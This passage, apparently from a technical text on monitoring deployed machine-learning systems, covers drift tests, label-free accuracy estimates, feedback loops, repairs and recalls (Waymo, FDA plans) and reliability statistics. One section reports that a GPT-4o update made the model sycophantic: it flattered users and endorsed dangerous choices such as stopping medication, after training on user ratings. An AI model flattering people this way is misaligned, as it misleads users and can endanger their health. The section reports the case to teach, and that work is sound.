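Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, used a permutation test to judge whether a distance was larger than chance would produce. They first calculated the distance between 200 reference images and 200 new ones. Then they mixed all 400, divided them at random into two groups of 200, and calculated the distance between the groups. They did this 999 times. The p-value is (1 + b)/1,000, where b is the number of random divisions that gave a distance at least as large as the real one.

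The test works without labels but needs a suitable reference set. If the reference scans all come from summer, the first winter will set off an alarm. The test also can't detect a pure concept shift, such as the new definition of sepsis, because the inputs stay the same.

### Drift without harm and harm without drift

A monitor can detect a change in a model's inputs even when the model's accuracy hasn't fallen. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, with 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario and a model that recognised 14 findings. When the first wave arrived, the model's average AUC hardly moved, but a drift test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data after a delay.

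Kore and colleagues conclude that a hospital can't rely on performance figures to reveal drift and should monitor the inputs as well. However, the stable AUC is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and so the AUC couldn't measure whether the model handled the new disease sensibly. In addition, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues acknowledge that drift can make such labels less accurate too.

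They also artificially changed the mix of patients to see how large a shift had to be for the test to detect it. A 5% increase in the share of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough, but the share of patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sample size mattered even more. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. The lung screening programme produces 4,000 scans in about a month, while the small clinic would need two years.

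Badea and colleagues showed more clearly that drift can occur without harm. The last layer of a typical image classifier calculates its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is the model's internal list of numbers for the image. Any change δ to h for which Wδ = 0 leaves every output the same. The team made such changes in two public chest X-ray models. A drift test on h raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs, which had changed by less than a trillionth, raised none.

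They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the outputs in 52%. But the size of the internal change was no better than assuming average harm at predicting how much the probabilities would worsen. The average shift in the output probabilities predicted this harm with less than half the error. It predicted losses in AUC poorly, and the internal numbers did better there, so the right signal depends on the kind of harm the hospital wants to detect.

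Drift tests can also miss harmful changes. In a follow-up, Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the outputs of two other models. The test on the internal numbers missed all six shifts, including four that made the probabilities less accurate and set off the alarm on the outputs. The two main models were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the alterations were artificial. Neither weakness affects the basic demonstration, since the changes with Wδ = 0 could not have harmed the outputs of any model.

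An input alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate, for instance by checking the scanner's settings or getting expert labels for a sample of recent scans. The alarm alone is a poor reason to switch a tool off, and a tool still needs checking when there has been no alarm.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own scores

If a model's scores were perfectly calibrated, a hospital could calculate its accuracy without any labels. A scan with a score of 0.3 would count as three-tenths of a cancer. The estimated sensitivity is the sum of the scores of the flagged scans divided by the sum of all the scores:

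$$\widehat{\text{sensitivity}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} p_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} p_i}.$$

In the running example, the scores of the 2,925 flagged scans should add up to 450 and those of the 47,075 cleared scans to 50, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 450 out of 500, or 90%.

This calculation is useful only if scores near zero are correct to within less than a tenth of a percentage point. The tool gives the cleared scans an average risk of 0.11%. If their true average risk is 0.21%, the tool is missing 100 cancers and its sensitivity is 80%.

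The estimate is also weakest in the most dangerous case. Suppose new scanner software makes 50 tumours a year invisible to the tool, so that scans it used to flag now score close to zero. True sensitivity falls to 80%. The total score of the flagged scans falls by at most 50, so the estimate is still at least 400/450, or 89%, because it effectively counts the lost cancers as healthy patients.

Several methods correct a model's overconfidence using labelled data from before release. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that average confidence equals the measured accuracy on that data. Average thresholded confidence uses a cut-off t, chosen so that the share of labelled cases with confidence above t equals the measured accuracy. Current accuracy is then estimated as the share of new cases with confidence above t.

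These corrections can fail when the inputs change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on one population often lose their calibration on another, even when the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that performance estimates based on average confidence tend to be too high after a shift. Overestimates are the worst kind of error for a safeguard because they delay the alarm.

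Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, measured how far off such estimates are. They tested several methods on everyday photographs and skin lesions under 197 kinds of shift, first with one correction for all classes and then with a separate one for each. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Quantity estimated | One correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
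|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision (share of flagged cases that are true) | 31.2 | 27.0 |
| AUC | 9.2 | 6.0 |

Separate corrections helped throughout, and combining several kinds of confidence score helped further. The best single method estimated accuracy to within about three points. But accuracy is not very useful for a rare disease, and an average error of 15 points in sensitivity is larger than the 10-point drop, from 90% to 80%, that the screening programme is meant to detect.

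Other methods estimate current performance from old labelled cases. Importance weighting calculates an error rate in which each old case has weight w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x), so that kinds of case that have become more common count for more. It assumes that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. Optimal transport pairs each new case with a similar old one and uses the old case's label. It assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the people they describe have not.

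Leest and colleagues compared the two methods on their example of the music service. They measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Cause of the change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
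| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes and badly for the other. When both causes were present, doing nothing gave a better estimate than either method. Some such assumption is unavoidable, as *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) also argues, because unlabelled data alone don't determine how many answers are wrong. Leest and colleagues' solution is to log faults in the pipeline separately, reproduce them on old labelled data, and only then adjust for the change in users.

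Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does this and tracks how often the predicted error exceeds a threshold, while limiting false alarms. The second model has to be good, which can be hard to achieve. When Badea and colleagues trained error predictors for their two X-ray models, the predictors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error.

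### Correcting machine-made labels with a few true ones

Between waiting for every label and doing without them lies a compromise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label many cases cheaply, then use a small number of true labels to measure and remove that model's bias. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

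$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\tilde{R}_{\text{many}}}_{\text{machine labels, many cases}} + \underbrace{\left(R_{\text{few}} - \tilde{R}_{\text{few}}\right)}_{\text{correction from the few checked cases}}.$$

For example, a language model might answer patients' questions while a second model, used as a judge, marks 12% of 1,500 answers as wrong. Experts check another 100 answers and find 15 wrong. The judge marks only eight of those 15 as wrong, along with two good answers. Its estimate of the error rate for these 100 answers is therefore 10%, while the true rate is 15%, so the judge's figures are about five percentage points too low. Adding five points to the original 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%.

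The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is, as long as the experts' cases are a random sample of current ones. A good judge also makes the estimate more precise. Here it reduces the standard error from about 3.6 percentage points, with the 100 expert labels alone, to about 3.1. If the judge's labels had differed from the experts' on a quarter of the answers, they would have made the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both machine-labelled terms by a factor η, which shrinks towards zero when the judge's past labels have been of little use.

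They insert this estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, and the limit on false alarms still holds. In one experiment, they monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. Each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled answers. From step 200 they mixed in questions too hard for the model, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the test that used only true labels. The choice of judge made a larger difference. The average alarm came at step 450 with the strongest judge and step 509 with the weakest.

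The gain is modest, and both tests took more than 200 steps to detect the problem. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms further. In an image task, a test that used no true labels raised no alarm in the time available, which supports collecting at least a few.

The method works well for language models because their errors are fairly common and an expert can often recognise one at once. It would help the lung screening programme much less, because a small random sample of cleared scans would usually contain no missed cancers, and even an expert can't always recognise a missed cancer from the scan alone.

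### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Even true labels can mislead if people act on the model's output. Suppose a hospital alert flags 1,000 patients a year, and each would have a 30% chance of deteriorating without treatment. Staff treat all of them, and treatment halves the risk, so 150 patients deteriorate instead of 300. An analyst who compares alerts with outcomes finds that 15% of the flagged patients deteriorated and concludes that the model exaggerates the risk, an apparent error that grows as treatment becomes more effective.

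Researchers call this effect performativity. Retraining on such data can do harm because the new model learns that these patients are fairly safe and stops flagging them, so nobody treats them early. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that naive updating can make models worse in this way.

Feedback loops can also hide a real decline in performance. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for patients with a high predicted risk. The patients who get no follow-up are then mostly low-risk, which makes the model's predictions of low risk look more reliable than they are.

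The screening tool is less affected by this problem, because treatment doesn't change whether a tumour was on the scan. But flagged patients are more likely to have a biopsy, which causes a related problem with the tool's labels.

One remedy is to leave treatment partly to chance. If the hospital randomly withholds early treatment from 5% of flagged patients, it can estimate the untreated risk as

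$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\text{untreated}_i\}\, Y_i}{p_i},$$

where Y_i is 1 if patient i deteriorates and p_i = 0.05 is the chance of going untreated. Of the 50 untreated patients, about 15 deteriorate, and each counts as 20, which recovers the true figure of 300. The cost is high. Seven or eight patients a year deteriorate who would have been safe with treatment, and the estimate still has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Few ethics committees would accept this for sepsis, though they might for a reminder or a follow-up call of uncertain value.

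Hospitals can also estimate p_i from records of how clinicians decide. This requires an initial period devoted to learning their habits. It also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated. Nobody can fully verify these assumptions, and the second becomes less plausible as the model gets better and clinicians follow it more closely.

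A third approach, which uses no weights, is to have the model predict each patient's risk under both options, say 30% without treatment and 15% with it. The monitor then compares the outcome with the prediction for the option the patient received. If 150 of the 1,000 treated patients deteriorate, the 15% prediction was right. The monitor can work without untreated patients, but then it can't detect that the 30% figure has become wrong. Unless treatment is random, this approach still assumes that the records include the reasons for the clinicians' choices.

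Feng and colleagues compared CUSUM charts based on these approaches in simulations with a sudden decline after 500 patients. The chart that ignored treatment was the quickest when the decline affected everyone, partly because the treatment effect had already pushed its figures down, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the charts that accounted for treatment, the one that compared outcomes with predicted risks was consistently the most likely to detect the decline. Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the decline concerned the option that clinicians seldom chose.

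An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), applied a similar chart to a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea after surgery during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its simulations suggest that clinicians who trust a model too much can delay the discovery that it has got worse.

These results favour checking predicted risks, but the check works only for a model that was well calibrated at the start. If the predictions were already wrong for some small group of patients, the chart will raise an alarm even if performance has not declined. Nor does the check show whether using the model prevents harm. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, conclude that without data from deliberate interventions, evaluations of such models either need strong assumptions,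 give only best-case bounds or fail to measure anything meaningful. Introducing an alert one ward at a time, in random order, provides some of those data.

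## Responding to an alarm and checking the repair

An alarm indicates that something has probably changed, but it seldom shows what changed. The people in charge have to contain the harm, find the cause, choose a remedy, verify it and watch the system again, in that order. Choosing a remedy before finding the cause can make things worse. For example, if a faulty data feed has added noise to the scans, a model retrained on them adapts to the noise and may do badly once somebody repairs the feed.

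### From alarm to cause

Suppose the small clinic's chart raises an alarm after three missed cancers in 12 weeks. The duty radiologist switches the tool off at the clinic that day, and radiologists read its scans, about 38 a week, without it. They also have to reread the scans that the tool has already cleared. The chart takes about 25 weeks to detect a fall to 60% sensitivity, and the tool clears about 900 of the clinic's scans in that time. One radiologist rereading 50 a day can finish them in less than four weeks. Before anyone changes the software, the medical physicist copies the logs, settings and images, since an update could erase the evidence.

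The alarm may also be false. False alarms occur by chance about once every seven years at the setting used in the monitoring plan's clinic chart. If real declines occur once in ten years, about four alarms in ten are real. That is enough to justify switching off a tool that staff can easily do without, but not rebuilding it.

If the misses are real, the team has four main suspects:

| Possible cause | Check | Finding that would point to it |
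|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Run the 100 stored scans again, then compare the settings of old and new images | The stored scans score as before, but new images have a different dose or format |
| Population | Compare patients' ages, smoking histories and symptoms with last year's | The clinic has begun to scan people whom doctors referred with symptoms |
| Model | Run the current and previous versions on the same recent scans | Only the current version misses the cancers |
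| Users | Compare recent scans with the conditions of use | Staff have sent the tool scans of people with earlier lung surgery |

### Five remedies compared

The remedies differ greatly in speed, and the slowest is also the hardest to check:

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Main risk | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | Minutes | Staff may lack the time or practice to take over | The harm is severe and nobody knows the cause |
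| Return to the previous version | Hours to a day, if the maker has kept it ready | Faults that the update repaired come back | The trouble began with an update |
| Narrow the conditions of use | Hours to days | Staff or software may fail to recognise the excluded cases | One site, machine or circumstance accounts for the errors |
| Recalibrate the scores or move the threshold | Days to weeks | A setting that helps one group can harm another | The model still ranks cases well |
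| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | The new model fails on cases that the old one got right | The model no longer separates diseased from healthy cases |

If the scanners or patients changed but the software didn't, returning to the previous version won't help. Recalibration often helps, as it did for the British mammography system. The clinic has too few cancers to set a new threshold from them, but it could choose the threshold at which the tool flags its usual 5.9% of scans. This assumes that the disease is as common as before and that the tool still ranks the clinic's scans correctly. If noise has hidden the tumours, the new threshold will restore the number of flags, but the tool will still miss the cancers.

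### How retraining can do damage

A retrained model may learn from outcomes that the old model altered. The hospital alert flags 1,000 patients who have a 30% risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 15% risk with it. Suppose the alert's threshold is 20% and the hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's records. The second model is trained on records of treated patients, so it estimates similar patients' risk at 15% and flags none of them. As a result, 300 patients deteriorate that year instead of 150. The third model is trained on the records of those untreated patients, so it estimates the risk at 30% and flags such patients again. If this cycle continues, 150 patients whom treatment would have protected deteriorate every other year.

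Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with about 130,000 intensive care admissions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). After one round of retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted deaths fell by 9% to 39%. The size of the loss depends on how often clinicians act on the predictions and how well their actions work, and the researchers had to assume values for both.

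Retraining the screening tool is risky because of selective labels. If the tool cleared scans without a human reading them, the 50 cancers it misses each year would be labeled healthy in the next training set, and retraining would reinforce its mistakes. The maker can avoid much of this by waiting for data from the cancer registry, but it would then have to train on older scans.

Retraining can also raise average performance while breaking cases that used to work. Suppose a new version of the tool finds 460 of the year's 500 cancers, up from 450. Behind the improvement could be these figures:

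| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Four hospitals, 480 cancers | 432 found | 454 found |
| Small clinic, 20 cancers | 18 found | 6 found |
| Total | 450 (90%) | 460 (92%) |

The maker can discover this by running both versions on the same scans and examining every case where they disagree. Here the new version finds at least 22 cancers that the old one missed, and misses at least 12 that the old one found. If those were the only disagreements, two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight, so even the overall gain is doubtful, though the loss at the clinic is not.

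Such losses also affect the people who work with the tool. Bansal and colleagues argued in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that users learn when they can trust a system, and that a more accurate version can make the team perform worse if it fails where they have learned to rely on it. They proposed measuring the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the table above, that share is at most 438 out of 450, or 97%, which again hides the clinic's loss unless the maker calculates the share for each site.

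### What the FDA can approve in advance

In the United States, the maker of a cleared medical device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes its intended changes when it first applies. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes as described without applying again.

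The August 2025 version of the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices recommends that each plan have three parts. The maker describes each planned modification, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The guidance is not binding, but a maker has to follow the plan the FDA authorised.

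For the lung screening tool, a plan might allow retraining on new scans from the named scanner models, or extending the tool to a similar scanner. Before releasing a new version under the plan, the maker would have to show on fresh test data that it reached 90% sensitivity overall and a stated minimum at every site. The maker would generally need a new submission to use the tool on people who have never smoked, to let it clear scans without a radiologist, or to relax the plan's test criteria.

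Planned changes have to be specific and testable, so the plan suits changes a maker can foresee, such as a new scanner. The repair for an unexpected fault may fall outside the plan and have to wait for review. Meanwhile, the hospital can stop using the tool, or use it on fewer patients, without asking anyone.

### Waymo and the school buses

US federal law doesn't require similar approval before a company changes a driverless car's software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also owns all the cars in its recalls, so it can update the whole fleet in days. Even so, some of its cars still passed stopped school buses after a repair meant to prevent this.

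The fault came from a software update, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The first known case was on 22 September.

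After media reports, NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo had therefore already made the repair when it filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

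In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, which counts 19 school bus violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that can't explain a further violation on 1 December, described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

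Five more violations occurred in about five school weeks after the fix, slightly fewer than the seven or eight expected at the old rate. If the fix had done nothing, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing five or fewer. The Austin figures are therefore consistent with a fix that worked partially or not at all.

One of the January incidents had a cause that the November fix didn't address. On 12 January, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. This is the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board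 (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but a test of the driving software alone could have missed this failure.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were collecting and dropping off children. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to. The incident of 12 January happened at about 7:55 a.m., so the cars were still running at those times. A temporary limit would have been more cautious until Waymo had evidence that the repair worked. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so withdrawing its cars could also lead to deaths, but the district was asking for only a few hours a day in one city, and a collision with a child could be fatal. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into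 Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), one car in Austin had stopped briefly and then proceeded while a pupil was crossing the street.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

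A majority of incidents after the repair date proves that the problem continued, but not that the repair had no effect. Austin had about 13 school weeks in the 2025 school year before that date and about 35 between that date and the query. If NHTSA's count covers the whole period, a repair that prevented 60% of incidents would still have left slightly more than half of them after the repair date. Fleet growth would raise that share. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

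Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March", Bot Mutiny reports. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, had earlier told ABC News in an interview quoted by Good Morning America that people shouldn't expect perfection and that the fixes made such situations "much less likely".

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo contained another fault much faster. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, the same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to further restrict where and when its cars could drive. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on the final software remedy, but its cars were no longer allowed to drive where and when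 floods on faster roads were likely. This protection depends on how well Waymo predicts those places and times.

Narrowing the conditions of use worked less well for freeway construction zones, because Waymo later widened those conditions again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the report, the software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

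Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more priority and slow a car down if it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

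More cars entered closed lanes that autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California's motor vehicle department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed, so it kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. Waymo described the recall as a standard step in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

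A second recall on the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already installed a fix for that fault.

The first of the eight incidents came at least 14 weeks after Waymo resumed freeway driving, so a team that watched closely for a month after the June repair could easily have declared it a success.

### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

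In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update, which reached all users by 25 April, had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users quickly posted examples of it praising absurd business plans or endorsing dangerous decisions, such as stopping prescribed medication.

OpenAI published an account the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Before release, the standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test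 for sycophancy and released the update.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because people tend to like flattery. It measured much the same thing as the ratings that had helped cause the problem, so asking more users the same question would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

Late on 27 April, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so most users had the faulty update for roughly four days. OpenAI could act this fast because it ran the model on its own servers, still had the old version and received complaints almost at once. It later said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numerical tests looked good.

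Waymo says the school bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, so it might also have gone back to the earlier version. But it had been using the August release widely for weeks before it found the cause, and going back could have revived faults that the release had repaired. A new fix avoids this problem but, unlike the old version, has no record on the road.

### How many fault-free encounters show that a repair worked

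The evidence needed depends on how often the fault occurred before and how large an improvement the team wants to show. If a car failed in a share p of its encounters with stopped school buses and the repair did nothing, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, an approximation known as the rule of three. To show that the repair removed at least a share r of the failures, the team needs about

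$$n = \frac{3}{(1-r)\,p}$$

encounters without a single failure.

Suppose that Waymo's cars in Austin met 300 stopped school buses a week, an invented figure, and failed 1.5 times, so that p is 0.5%:

| Claim about the repair | Fault-free encounters needed | School weeks |
|---|---|---|
| It did something | 600 | 2 |
| It removed at least half of the failures | 1,200 | 4 |
| It removed at least 90% | 6,000 | 20 |
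| It removed at least 99% | 60,000 | 200 |

If one failure occurs during the count, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and showing a 90% reduction takes about 32 weeks instead of 20. The number of weeks depends only on the old rate of 1.5 failures a week, so it would be the same if the cars met more buses but failed on a smaller share of them.

By this standard, Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March would be substantial evidence. The 12 citations in its recall report fell within about seven weeks. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the query, enough for more than 30 citations at the earlier rate. Having none would support a reduction of over 90%, if schools and police were still issuing citations as readily as before. That is a lot to assume, because the first incident Waymo found brought no citation. The statement is also compatible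 with NHTSA's finding, since the November fix may have failed to stop many incidents during the winter and later changes may have worked.

Staged tests can add encounters faster. Ekbatani reports that Waymo tested its software on Austin's school buses in December 2025. Such tests cover only the situations the testers think of, and a car that handled every staged bus correctly could still have driven on in January after the remote worker's answer. Cases that engineers used to design a repair are even weaker evidence, because the engineers adjusted the software until it passed them.

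The lung screening tool will still miss some cancers even if the fault is repaired perfectly. A tool with 60% sensitivity would detect six cancers in a row less than 5% of the time, so the clinic could show some improvement in about four months. To show a sensitivity above 90%, it would need 29 detections in a row, or about 17 months of cancers, and even a tool with a true sensitivity of 95% would achieve that less than a quarter of the time. The clinic would do better to restart its chart with the original baseline and have radiologists continue to read every scan first. If the maker releases another version during those months, the clinic has to start counting again, unless a comparison on the same scans shows that the two versions behave alike.

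## Estimating errors too rare to have been seen

After a repair, a team knows how often the old fault occurred, but for an error that has never appeared it has only a count of cases without one. Suppose the screening tool sometimes attaches one patient's result to another patient's scan, and an average of one mix-up per 100,000 scans gets past the staff. The programme handles 50,000 scans a year, so it has a 37% chance of going two years without one.

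### What a clean record proves

The rule of three, which gave the number of fault-free encounters needed to check a repair, also puts an upper bound on the rate of an error that nobody has seen. A record of n clean scans rules out, with 95% confidence, every error rate p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. If scans go wrong independently, the bound is the p that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

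Two years without an error, or 100,000 scans, show only that the error rate is below about three in 100,000. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 scans without an error, or six years. A tool has to be much better than that target to have a good chance of passing. For an 80% chance of six years without an error, its true error rate must be below about one in 1.3 million.

The n in the formula counts only cases in which the error could have occurred and somebody would have found out. If the hospital learns of only half the mix-ups, it needs 12 years without a known mix-up, instead of six, to establish the same bound. If an error can occur only in patients with cancer, six years provide 3,000 opportunities, and the bound is one in 1,000. The small clinic sees only 120 cancers in that time, so its bound is one in 40. The scans must also be independent. If a software fault can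 corrupt a whole day's results, the number of days is a better choice for n than the number of scans.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

Aviation has long required failure rates far below these, commonly less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical equipment on airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the software.

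Butler and Finelli (1993) made the same case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

When engineers fix each bug as it appears, they remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and contributes less to the risk. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bug fixes. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

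By their calculations, testing is practical only when a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test each one quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and that can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need just 1.3 years of testing. The screening tool is closer to this case than to flight software, since a computer could probably run decades' worth of scans through it in weeks. But the developer has to obtain those scans and know the right answer for each.

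Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of future use. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, and that beforehand the observer considered every failure rate λ equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving another t hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

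A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has even odds of running that long again without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require either observing a billion such hours first or having strong reasons for confidence before the test.

In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. In such tests, the main doubt is often whether the test equipment works and evaluates the outputs correctly. They also denied having set any universal numerical limit, because the feasible amount of evidence differs between systems.

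Road deaths are common by comparison, but still too rare to measure in tests before release. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

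Showing an improvement takes much longer. If driverless cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For injuries, the figure is 161 million miles. The death rate for human drivers has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars have now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's first calculation requires, though while carrying paying passengers rather than in tests. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with an estimated 1,024 for human drivers, and about three that caused serious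 injury or death, compared with an estimated 58. The table breaks down the injury crashes and those in which an airbag inflated. A dash means Waymo's summary gives no separate figure.

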